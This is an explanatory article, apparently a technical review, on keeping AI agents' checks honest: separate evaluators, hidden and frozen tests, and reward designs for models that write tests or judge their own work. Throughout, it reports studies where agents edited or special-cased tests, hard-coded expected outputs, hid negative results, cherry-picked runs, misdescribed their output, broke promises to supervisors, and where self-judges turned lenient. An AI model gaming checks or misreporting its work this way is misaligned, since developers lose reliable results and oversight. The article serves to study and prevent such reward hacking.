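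Even with the roles separated, early versions of the evaluator were lenient. They found real problems, then reasoned that these were minor and approved the work. They also tested superficially. But Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. One reason may be that an evaluator has only one job, so a developer can change its instructions without affecting how the generator builds.

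Calibrating the evaluator took several rounds. For visual design, Rajasekaran gave it examples scored in detail to reflect his own preferences. For software testing, he read its logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with, and changed its instructions to address them. Each criterion had a minimum score, and failing any one sent the work back. Both agents could read the criteria, so the criteria also shaped the work in unexpected ways. For example, the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" made the designs look more alike.

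Before each stage of building, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, then negotiated with the evaluator until they agreed. One stage had 27 criteria. Such an agreement stops the generator from redefining success later, but it can also pass the generator's misreading of the specification on to the evaluator. Having the evaluator first draft its own list from the specification would reduce that risk.

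Understanding Data's *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design* compares a single agent with a full system that included an evaluator. Each built an application that lets people make video games. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, but its games didn't respond to the controls. The full system took six hours and cost $200, over 20 times as much, and its games were playable. The comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator alone contributed, because the full system also had a planner, which expanded a one-sentence request into 16 features. It is also a single example, judged by the person who built the system.

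These runs used Claude Opus 4.5. With the stronger Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran stopped dividing the work into stages and had the evaluator review the application only after the generator had finished a complete version. Building a music editor this way took about four hours and $124. The evaluator still caught important gaps, such as clips that users couldn't drag along the timeline and a record button that didn't record anything.

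The evaluator had become unnecessary overhead on tasks the new model could already do reliably, but it still helped on tasks near the limit of the model's ability. That limit moves with each new model, so a developer should occasionally rerun a few tasks without the evaluator to see whether the results get worse.

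## Keeping the check fixed while the agent works

A good evaluator doesn't help much if the agent can pass by tailoring its work to the check or by changing the check itself. If the loop for `merge` ends when ten tests pass, the function can return anything for lists those tests don't cover. The agent may still write a correct program, since that is often the simplest way to pass, but the loop also accepts the many incorrect programs that pass.

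The evaluation gap is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones, and it can be computed for one program or a set of programs. Suppose each of ten visible tests covers one feature of `merge`, such as unsorted input, and each of ten hidden tests combines several features. A program that passes all the visible tests and six of the hidden ones has a gap of 100% − 60% = 40 points. Sion and April count whole programs instead of single tests. If nine of ten programs pass every visible test and five pass every hidden one, the gap is 90% − 50% = 40 points. The hidden pass rate matters as well as the gap, because a program that fails half the tests in each suite has a gap of zero.

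### Building only what the check looks at

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between agents' scores on visible and hidden tests across 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests exercised one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combined features in ways the specification required. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on tasks of every size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, although size only roughly predicted the gap.

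In one task, agents building a database often wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and each piece passed its own tests. The pieces didn't share information, so queries that combined these operations failed. One such program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the difference a "reward hacking gap", but they don't consider this case deliberate.

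Deliberate exploits were rare. In the most extreme one, an agent that was asked to write a compiler stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs instead. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded the genuine compiler because its visible score was lower.

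Adding visible tests that use several features together cut the database gap from 35 points to 9, but it widened the compiler gap by 25 points and barely changed several others. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to the difficulty of making features work together.

An accurate check can also fail to measure what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild an interactive table as a reusable library for another web framework. Because a library needs a program that uses it, the 222 tests ran on a demo application. Agents with access to the tests saw only each test's name and whether it passed. The researchers then checked whether the demo used the library for selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation, or implemented these features itself. Each row below covers the four features in each of three runs, for a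 total of 12.

| Access to the tests | Model | Tests passed | Features the demo handled itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165–189 | 0 of 12 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148–173 | 0 of 12 |
| Yes, with a warning not to treat them as the goal | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 | 0 of 12 |
| Yes, with a warning not to treat them as the goal | GPT-5.5 | 161–222 | 6 of 12 |
| Yes, with looser instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 | 4 of 12 |
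| Yes, with looser instructions | GPT-5.5 | 221–222 | 10 of 12 |

The agents delivered real but incomplete libraries when they didn't have the tests. With the tests, the behaviour was almost perfect, but parts of the library were often missing or unused. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single file with no library, but its final message described standalone components. In the run that scored 161, the agent had access to the tests but never used them, and its library was real.

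To confirm the audit, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the libraries. Disabling the resizing code in one GPT-5.5 library changed none of the 29 resizing results, while the same change to a Claude library that the demo did use broke 12. This check is useful for any builder because tests that still pass after the relevant code is disabled aren't testing that code. The study covers only one task, so it can't show how common the problem is.

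### Changing or dropping a check that fails

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) stud“what agents do when a test is wrong. It altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the specification, by changing one expected value or adding an assertion that conflicted with another. The instructions told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. An agent could pass only by violating the specification, so the pass rate measures how often agents did so.

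GPT-5 passed 76% of 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks when one value in the tests was changed, and 54% when the tests contained conflicting assertions. It passed only 2.9% of contest problems with one changed value, where it had no tools and worked on a single file. To pass, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI models used more varied methods, including code that behaved differently when it detected a test.

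Some of these violations may have come from confusion. Claude Opus 4.1 justified one as preserving compatibility with older versions, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the task. The models are from 2025, but the behaviour persists in later work. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that nearly every model it tested tried to exploit the reward, even in an environment hardened against this.

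An agent can ignore a failing test that it wrote itself, so it doesn't need to tamper with anything. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to programs in stages and usually dismissed their own failing tests. Of the stages that ended with a failing self-written test, 45.2% passed the hidden tests for the new feature, compared with 52.7% of those that ended with a passing one. Many of the dismissed tests may therefore have been wrong, but an agent that moves on without checking loses any information the test contained.

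### Choosing the metric or the run afterwards

An agent doing research can leave every test unchanged and still mislead by choosing which result to report. Suppose it runs the same method ten times and the scores vary randomly, with a standard deviation of one point. The best score will be about 1.5 points above the average, even though nothing has improved.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the researcher removed selection that the task didn't allow.

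*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of choices. Eight combinations of model and harness each attempted 100 research tasks based on published papers. The agents planned experiments, wrote and ran the code, analysed the results and reviewed their own reports. A separate agent then inspected the code, logs and reports for 45 kinds of failure.

| Failure | Share of the 800 runs |
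|---|---|
| Found a critical flaw in its own review but kept the conclusion | 82.5% |
| Claimed too much and concealed negative results | 78.1% |
| Validated the method in a circular way or relied on a shortcut | 69.0% |
| Used a metric that didn't match the task, often one that was easier to meet | 68.1% |

The judge's labels agreed fairly well with human experts' labels on 50 runs (0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The categories are broad, though, and 70 of the tasks had no explicit metric. Supplying a metric didn't solve the problem. One agent had to learn a method for solving equations from data, but it submitted a known formula without ever reading the training data and got an error close to zero.

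A false improvement can also misdirect later work. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined 310 experiments in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Of the results that agents interpreted as improvements, only 16% beat the best result so far, but later experiments built on 91%.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. It examined two research projects and found no significant reward hacking. The agents began with marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. A coordinating agent was explicitly instructed to double-check the other agents' work, and it caught five false or misleading reports. Two projects are too few to estimate how often this would work.

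### Whether reinforcement learning makes models follow the grader

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader accepts, so it could plausibly encourage all of these behaviours. This is hard to test, because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader and the developers favour the same behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what models believed, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

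They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader preferred double quotes in code and users preferred single quotes. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure was

grader gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Their tests covered three matters of coding style and 14 coding evaluations. On average, later versions sided more with the grader, whether it was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gap changed comparatively little in comparisons that didn't include the grader. The trend toward the grader was strong on some evaluations and weak or uncertain on others.

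They then studied honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

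The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The experiment doesn't involve checks the model wrote itself, and safety training might change the result. Still, the experiment gives developers a reason not to rely on instructions like "treat the tests as an aid", especially if the model has learned that passing tests earns the reward.

### Freezing the check and changing it openly

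The simplest protection is to save a copy of the check before work starts, keep it where the agent can't change it, and score the work with only that copy. Zhong and colleagues tried a version of this by making the tests read-only and undoing any edits before scoring. This was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it couldn't stop agents from writing code that treated the tests as special cases.

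In research, the metric and the rules for choosing a run also need to be frozen. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) gives an example of an agreement that fixes one main score and the comparison method in advance, forbids dropping failed runs, and keeps the final evaluation sealed until the agent has committed to a candidate. This reduces flexibility, because an agent may learn halfway through that another metric would be better. The agent can still report that metric if it says when and why it chose it.

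Freezing a check also preserves its mistakes. In *EvalResearchBench* (2026), agents built and revised an evaluator, then froze it before an independent assessment. Some frozen evaluators still cut off answers, ran out of budget or let a few heavily weighted questions dominate the score. The agent should therefore test a check on known candidates before freezing it.

Even tests from established benchmarks sometimes have to change. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) includes 75 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems, whose tests were so narrow that someone later repaired them. Its method for finding such tests also suits disputes during a run. A model lists what the tests require and marks each requirement as stated in the specification, established by convention or left open. For each open requirement, it describes a reasonable solution that would fail. A workable procedure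 for changing a frozen check is:

1. The agent stops and quotes the part of the specification that the check contradicts.
2. A person or a fresh session decides, using the specification and not the agent's summary.
3. The system saves both versions with the reason for the change, then reruns earlier candidates on the new one.

Good evidence supports giving agents a way to stop. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a faulty task and end the run, GPT-5 passed 9% of tasks with conflicting assertions, down from 54%, and o3 passed 12%, down from 49%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The option slightly reduced performance on ordinary tasks, and someone has to respond to the flags.

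A record of changes should cover discarded runs too. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) requires research systems to log every trial under version control, so that an auditor can see what the systems left out. The log also has to link each reported number to its source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that about four in five unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong run, metric or experiment. A check that only searched the files for each number would have accepted at least 87% of these misattributed numbers.

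*Inference after coding agents* (2026) offers a partial remedy when nobody fixed the analysis in advance. The method replays the agent on resampled versions of the data to estimate how often a favourable result leads the agent to choose the same analysis, then corrects the reported p-value. This requires running the agent many times.

### Hiding some of the tests

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero in ImpossibleBench, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Cuadron and Gupta measured a similar drop in performance for two models, which scored 4 to 5 points higher on later requests when tests of earlier features stayed visible in the project. The visible tests caught regressions, but they also revealed names and conventions that later tests assumed.

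That kind of information belongs in the specification. *Relic* (2026) proposes the rule that a benchmark may hide test cases but not requirements. If the specification requires two file formats, a hidden test may use an unfamiliar file in either format, but it shouldn't require a third format.

Telling the agent that hidden tests exist may also help. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one of two agents memorised the examples that determined its score. It stopped doing so once the instructions disclosed a separate held-out set.

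Hidden tests become less useful as the agent learns from them. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) hides 30% to 60% of its tests, but in production it makes a hidden test visible once the agent fails it, so someone then has to write new hidden tests. Repeated submissions can also leak information. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite.

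Sion and April recommend that when the agent fails, the evaluator return only a counterexample, with the input, the observed behaviour and the requirement it violated. For `merge`, the evaluator could report that 9–10 and 10–11 stayed separate although the specification includes both endpoints. The agent can then fix the general rule without seeing the other tests. It could also fix only that input, so the evaluator needs fresh examples of the same requirement. Ma and colleagues' agents tailored their code to the tests without seeing any test code, so withholding the code isn't enough. Sion and April's study doesn't isolate the effect of returning counterexamples.

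### Running the final check in a clean environment

An agent's working environment may contain altered tests, leftover files or a changed configuration. The final check should therefore run on a copy of the delivered work in a fresh environment, with the frozen tests added only after the agent has stopped. Grading a copy also keeps hidden tests out of later tasks. Cuadron and Gupta first graded work inside the agent's environment, and the hidden tests for one request remained there for the next. They later graded a disposable copy instead, so that no hidden test reached the agent.

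Good work can fail a clean run if the agent installed something it needed and didn't record it. That failure is still useful when the user would have to install the software too. For research, the equivalent is to retrain the chosen candidate from scratch and evaluate it on unused data, which can take as much compute as the original run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) shows why this can be worth doing. The agents' gains shrank by two thirds on data from a later year, and the highest-scoring runs were disproportionately likely to have broken the rules. The paper recommends auditing runs before ranking them, since ranking by score alone would tend to put the rule-breaking runs first.

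## Training a model to write better tests

Keeping a test away from the agent doesn't improve the test. A developer who can train the model can also score each test it writes and reinforce those that score well, but the difficulty is choosing how to score them.

Suppose a model writes eight versions of `merge`. Two are correct, four use `<` and keep touching intervals separate, and two crash when the list has more than one interval. The model also writes five tests, and the developer tries two obvious ways to reward each test. One gives a point if correct programs pass the test, and the other gives a point for each program that fails it.

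| Test | Programs that pass | Points if correct code passes | Points for failing programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–11 and 10–12 give 9–12 | Correct, `<` | 1 | 2 |
| 9–10 and 10–11 give 9–11 | Correct | 1 | 6 |
| 9–10 and 10–11 stay separate | `<` | 0 | 4 |
| 9–11 and 10–12 give 9–13 | None | 0 | 8 |
| 9–10 alone gives 9–10 | All | 1 | 0 |

If a model is rewarded for writing tests that correct code passes, it can score perfectly with trivial tests like the single interval, which every program handles. If it is rewarded for tests that programs fail, 9–13 earns the most points because it is a mistake that no program can match. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) describes the same trade-off between inputs hard enough to trigger errors and inputs easy enough for the model to predict the right output.

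### The reward in CURE

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives a reward that balances the two. Its system, CURE, trains one model to write both programs and tests. The reward is based on how people use such tests, which is to choose the program that passes the most of them. Tests are therefore good if correct programs pass more of them than incorrect programs do.

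The derivation uses three probabilities:

- pᵤ is the chance that a generated test is right.
- p₀₁ is the chance that an incorrect program passes a right test.
- p₀₀ is the chance that an incorrect program passes a wrong test.

A correct program is assumed to pass every right test and fail every wrong one, so it passes a generated test with probability pᵤ. An incorrect program passes with probability pᵤp₀₁ + (1 − pᵤ)p₀₀. The difference is

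μ = pᵤ(1 − p₀₁) − (1 − pᵤ)p₀₀

After m tests, the correct program leads by m × μ on average. Adding tests makes the correct program more likely to win if μ is positive, but makes the incorrect one more likely to win if μ is negative.

Both cases can arise with `merge`. The table below compares a correct program with one that uses `<`. In each column, 60 of every 100 tests check ordinary overlaps, which both programs handle, and 40 check touching intervals.

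| | Most touching tests are right | Most touching tests are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Touching tests that expect a merger (right) | 30 | 10 |
| Touching tests that expect separation (wrong) | 10 | 30 |
| pᵤ | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| p₀₁ | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| p₀₀ | 1 | 1 |
| Tests the correct program passes | 90% | 70% |
| Tests the `<` program passes | 70% | 90% |
| μ | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Chance that the correct program scores higher, 1 test | 30% | 10% |
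| The same, 16 tests | 87% | 6% |
| The same, 100 tests | Over 99% | Under 1% |

In the right-hand column, 70% of the tests are right, and the vote still favours the wrong program. The wrong tests outweigh the right ones because they all contain the same mistake as that program. If they had contained scattered mistakes that no program shared, p₀₀ would have been 0 and μ would have been +0.1.

### Estimating the reward from a table of results

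During training, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem, and the system runs every program on every test. Each problem also comes with trusted tests. A program that passes all of them counts as correct, and any other program counts as incorrect. A generated test counts as right if every correct program passes it. Putting these estimates into the formula for μ, and dropping a constant, gives a simple rule:

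- If every correct program passes the test, its reward is the number of incorrect programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, its reward is minus the number of incorrect programs that pass it.

The five `merge` tests then score +2, +6, −4, 0 and 0. Training compares tests written for the same problem, so the trivial test and the 9–13 mistake both fall below the average of 0.8, and the model becomes less likely to write them. The rule needs a mixture of correct and incorrect programs. If all 16 are correct, every test scores 0, and if all 16 are incorrect, the table doesn't show which tests are right.

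The CURE researchers emphasise that their method needs no correct program to learn from, but it does need the trusted tests, which label the programs and also supply the coder's reward. Liang and colleagues likewise note that a method can do without reference code and still depend on reference supervision.

Training on 4,500 contest problems raised the share of correct tests written by models with 7 and 14 billion parameters by 37.8 percentage points, averaged over five benchmarks. A model can raise this share by choosing easier inputs, so the increase alone is weak evidence of better tests. Training also raised accuracy by 9.0 points when using 16 generated tests to choose among 16 candidate programs, which is stronger evidence. Part of that gain came from better candidates, because the accuracy of a single attempt rose too, by 5.3 points.

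In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with CURE wrote tests that were used to choose among programs written by GPT-4o-mini. The chosen programs were correct 5.5 percentage points more often than when GPT-4o-mini wrote the tests itself.

The derived reward also did better than the obvious alternative of rewarding tests only when correct code passed them. With the derived reward, incorrect programs passed 36.5% of right tests, down from 42.2%, and 9.1% of wrong tests, down from 14.7%.

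### Rewarding the test writer for catching faults

Adversarial training sets two models against each other. In *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025) train a coder to pass tests and a test writer to catch the coder's faults. With no further safeguard, the test writer could win by expecting 9–13. Their system, UTRL, therefore runs every test on a reference solution and discards those that the reference fails before it counts any faults. The reward for a set of tests is

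0.85 × (programs that fail a valid test ÷ all programs) + 0.15 × (valid tests ÷ the larger of 12 and the number of tests)

In the `merge` example, three of the five tests are valid, and each of the six incorrect programs fails at least one valid test. The reward is 0.85 × 6/8 + 0.15 × 3/12, or about 0.68. Without the filter, the test that expects 9–13 would have raised the share of failing programs to 8/8, because the two correct programs fail it.

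The filter makes a wrong test worthless to the test writer but doesn't penalise it, so the formula has a second term. Lee and colleagues compared different weightings after 50 training steps by using each model's tests to choose among 32 programs written by another model, Qwen3-8B.

| What the reward counts | Valid tests | Chosen program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Valid tests only | 64.3% | 13.1% |
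| Both, weighted as above | 57.2% | 13.8% |
| Caught faults only | 49.7% | 11.5% |

The minimum of 12 tests matters too. When Lee and colleagues removed it, the model learned to copy two or three basic examples from the problem statement, which are almost certain to be valid.

Programs chosen using tests from a fully trained 4-billion-parameter test writer were correct 14.9% of the time, compared with 8.0% for an average candidate. The figure was 13.3% with tests by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, and 20.3% with the trusted tests. Training with the test writer's tests also improved the coder, which solved 15.3% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 15.9% for a coder trained on the trusted tests.

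The two models stopped improving against each other fairly quickly. After the coder's first round of training, the share of its programs that the test writer caught fell from 0.63 to 0.38. More training raised it to 0.45, but a third round brought no notable improvement.

Lee and colleagues also compared UTRL with CURE, using the same 7-billion-parameter starting model and the same number of training problems. Selecting programs with UTRL's tests yielded a correct one 14.1% of the time, compared with 9.7% for CURE's. Besides using different rewards, UTRL trains the model to write a whole set of tests at once, while CURE trains it to write one test at a time, which does less to discourage repetition.

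Even after training, up to about a third of UTRL's tests were invalid. Such a test writer is still useful for ranking candidate programs, but it is less suited to deciding when an agent may stop, because a rule that requires a program to pass every test would reject most correct programs.

### Letting the test writer read the code

In UTRL, the test writer sees only the problem. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) also show it the program it is trying to break. They argue that this would be unsafe if a single model wrote both the programs and the tests, because it could write easy tests for its own programs and gain more reward as a coder than it lost as a tester. They call this self-collusion. Two separate models with opposed rewards don't have this incentive.

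Code-A1 also relies on a reference solution. If a test has a usable input but the wrong expected output, the system substitutes the reference's output before judging the coder. The mistake still lowers the test writer's validity score, which counts for half of its reward. The other half depends on how many of the tests the coder fails. Removing the validity half made training unstable, and removing the other half made the tests trivial.

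Showing the test-writing model the code helped in this system. Without the code, the smallest coding model's accuracy on HumanEval+ fell from 72.7% to 68.7%. Konstantinou and colleagues found that showing faulty code was harmful, apparently because models copied expected outputs from it. In this system, the reference solution corrects those outputs.

In one example, a program had to find all distinct triplets with a given sum. It mishandled repeated numbers but passed the human-written tests and those from the untrained test writer. After training, the test writer produced tests with lists such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposed the fault.

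The overall gains were modest. With 7-billion-parameter models, the coder averaged 70.7% on three benchmarks, compared with 70.4% when trained on human-written tests and the same when one model played both roles without seeing the code. Most of the generated tests were still invalid, though the valid share rose from about 29% to 37%.

A further experiment suggests that a model has to practise predicting outputs to write valid tests, even if the training system can supply the outputs. When the test writer produced only inputs and the reference provided every output, the coder did almost as well as before. But when the test writer later had to produce complete tests, only 11% were valid, a smaller share than before training.

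Other systems use similar safeguards. *ATGen* (2025) counts a caught fault only after a reference solution confirms the test. *Ockhamareto* (2026) weights passing the reference at 0.2 and detecting deliberate changes to it at 0.8. It gives no weight to coverage, because a model could raise coverage by running a line and asserting only that the result isn't empty.

Filtering tests with a reference solution fully protects correct code only if there is one right output. A test that expects `merge` to return periods in the reference's order would pass the filter but fail a correct program that uses another order, and the test writer would be rewarded for it. Developers therefore need to allow for legitimate differences when comparing outputs, for example by sorting both lists first.

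### Learning to check from a stronger model

An agent at a command line also has to decide what to check, read the results and repair what it finds. Luo and colleagues, who had found that such agents overlook many errors and repair only about half of those they expose, trained all of this by imitation. The usual method, full-trajectory distillation, has a stronger model (the teacher) complete tasks from start to finish and trains a weaker one (the student) to copy it. The student then learns to check the teacher's work, which may contain different mistakes from its own. Their alternative works as follows:

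1. The student works on a task until it has a complete candidate, right or wrong.
2. The teacher takes over with the same history and environment. A temporary instruction tells it to check the candidate, repair any faults and check again.
3. The system keeps the run only if the final result passes the task's official tests, and deletes the temporary instruction.
4. The student trains on the run, but learns to imitate only the teacher's part. Its own part serves as context.

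If the candidate is already correct, the teacher demonstrates how to check it and stop. The teacher was GLM-5.2, which solved 78.7% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. For each student, the two methods used the same tasks and the same number of runs, about 7,500. The students also attempted SWE-bench Verified, which the training didn't target.

| Student | Benchmark | Before training | Full-trajectory distillation | Teacher's checks and repairs only |
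|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Terminal-Bench | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Terminal-Bench | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

On Terminal-Bench, the new method, in which students copy only the checks and repairs, beat full-trajectory distillation by 8.6, 8.2 and 4.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, full-trajectory distillation lowered the students' scores by 6 to 26 points, while the new method lowered the smallest student's score by 2 points and raised the other two students' scores.

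To test whether it matters that the student produces its own candidates, Luo and colleagues trained the smallest student on four sets of runs that differed only in which model had produced the candidate. The student solved 33.3% of tasks with its own candidates and 29.2% with the teacher's. Candidates from two related models gave results in between, but these varied too much between runs to be clearly worse than the results with the student's own.

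Better checking explains only part of the improvement. Averaged over the three students, first candidates were correct 5.5 points more often than before training, although the students had not been trained to produce them. The net gain from work after the first candidate grew by 7.2 points. That figure combines finding errors with repairing them, so it doesn't show how many more errors the students found. The trained students turned a correct candidate into a wrong result in fewer than 2% of runs.

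### Training without anything trusted

All these methods depend on something that the model being trained didn't produce.

| Method | What it needs | What that decides |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | Trusted tests for each problem | Which programs are correct |
| UTRL and Code-A1 | A correct program for each problem | Which tests are valid |
| Luo and colleagues' distillation | A stronger model and official tests | How to check and repair, and which runs to copy |

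Many tasks have none of these. *Code-A1* suggests that agreement among several programs might replace the reference solution. *CoSPlay* (2026) already uses agreement this way, but while solving a problem rather than during training. It improves programs and tests together over several rounds and groups the programs by their outputs. Programs in larger groups were correct more often on average, so group size is a useful signal when nothing better is available.

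An average can hide the cases that matter most, however. In the `merge` example, the largest group consists of the four programs that use `<`. If the developer applied CURE's rule but treated that group as correct, the rewards would change as follows:

| Test | Reward with trusted labels | Reward with the largest group as the label |
|---|---|---|
| 9–11 and 10–12 give 9–12 | +2 | +2 |
| 9–10 and 10–11 give 9–11 | +6 | −2 |
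| 9–10 and 10–11 stay separate | −4 | +4 |
| 9–11 and 10–12 give 9–13 | 0 | 0 |
| 9–10 alone gives 9–10 | 0 | 0 |

Training would now discourage the only test that exposes the mistake and encourage the test that enforces it. The coder would then learn from those tests, so the next group of programs that use `<` would probably be larger.

A more promising way to save on trusted material is to train one model with it, then use that model's tests to train others. The CURE researchers used tests from their trained 4-billion-parameter model as the only reward for training a 14-billion-parameter model. Over 150 steps, the larger model improved about as much as it did with trusted tests. The experiment was short, and a longer one would give the larger model more time to exploit inputs that the tests don't cover. A developer who tries this should keep some trusted tests out of training and use them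 to check whether the gains are real.

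## Training the evaluator on a separate objective

In CURE and UTRL, the test writer's reward comes from running programs, so a wrong test can be detected when correct code fails it. If the evaluator is a model that reads the work and gives a verdict, no code is run, and the generator's reward is the evaluator's approval. A model that does both jobs can raise this reward by doing better work or by approving more of the work it already does.

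### How a shared judge becomes lenient

Suppose a model writes documentation for `merge` and judges it against a checklist. Its average reward is

share of items met × TPR + share of items not met × (1 − TNR)

The table starts with drafts that meet 60% of the items and a judge with roughly the accuracy that Dash and colleagues measured for the smaller of their two separate judges.

| Change | Items met | Met items accepted | Unmet items accepted | Average reward |
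|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 87% | 28% | 0.63 |
| Better drafts | 80% | 87% | 28% | 0.75 |
| More lenient judging | 60% | 95% | 45% | 0.75 |
| Perfect drafts | 100% | 87% | 28% | 0.87 |
| Always saying yes | 60% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

Better drafts and more lenient judging can raise the reward by the same amount, but leniency can raise it further. Perfect drafts receive only 0.87 because the judge sometimes rejects good work, while a judge that approves every draft gives 1.00.

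Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B with itself as the judge. The measured reward rose, but the model's IFEval score, which a program computes, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps. They call this always-yes collapse and give two reasons for it. The judge shares the generator's tendencies, so it may be most overconfident about the answers the generator produces most easily. Each update also changes both the generator and the judge, and the reward does not favour improving the answers over making the judge more lenient.

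Self-judging can work better than this. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model judged its own open-ended answers and improved almost as much as it did with judges of up to 30 billion parameters.

### Giving the judge its own reward

The remedy in Soft-SVeRL is to train the same model separately as a judge. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) uses the simplest form of such an objective, in which the judge earns a reward if its verdict matches a known label. Approving a wrong answer then costs the judge as much as rejecting a right one. Soft-SVeRL combines this reward with other safeguards:

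- Repeated votes: the model judges each checklist item three or eight times, which makes the generator's reward less noisy.
- Labelled examples: the model practises judging items whose correct verdicts are known.
- Replay: the model also practises on its own recent answers, labelled by its own votes. With eight votes, six or more "yes" votes label an item as met, three or fewer label it as unmet, and the system skips the rest.
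- A penalty: if an answer fails any item, the system penalises the "yes" votes it received.

Only the labelled examples bring in outside information, since the replay labels come from the judge itself. The penalty can also apply to correct votes, because an incomplete answer usually meets some requirements. This may be why a penalty weight of 0.1 worked better than 0.5.

| Judge | Training steps | IFEval |
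|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| The model itself, labelled examples and penalty, 3 votes | 100 | 75.6% |
| The same, with replay | 100 | 76.3% |
| The same, with replay and 8 votes | 100 | 77.0% |
| A frozen copy of the initial model | 200 | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, frozen | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, frozen | 200 | 84.0% |

The training lengths differ, so the table is not a fair ranking. The stabilised runs lasted only 100 steps, while the unprotected model collapsed over 400, so they don't show that the safeguards would hold in longer training.

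The frozen copy helps separate the effects of the judge's leniency and ability. Its weights never changed, so it couldn't become more lenient. The generator kept its initial score but learned nothing useful, presumably because the copy couldn't tell better answers from worse ones reliably enough. The GPT-OSS judges were also frozen, but the generator gained 8.5 and 10.1 points with them. Freezing the judge seems to have prevented the damage, while the improvement came from using a more capable judge.

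The model that judged itself with all the safeguards gained about three points, perhaps because the labelled examples made it a better judge. However, it voted up to eight times on each item, while the frozen copy voted only once. The experiment also covers only one model and one kind of task, so it can't show how much a separate objective would help a stronger model.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the problem of invented faults

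In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied separate objectives to mathematical proofs, which ordinary programs can't check unless the proofs are in a formal language. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw.

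A verifier learned to list the problems in a proof and predict the expert's score. Its reward, provided that it used the required format, was

1 − |predicted score − expert score|

Under this rule, the verifier earns no reward for leniency, such as giving 1 to a proof that the expert scored 0. But the reward depends only on the score, so the verifier could report a nonexistent fault in a flawed proof, miss the real one, and still earn full reward. A generator given this feedback would try to repair a step that was already right.

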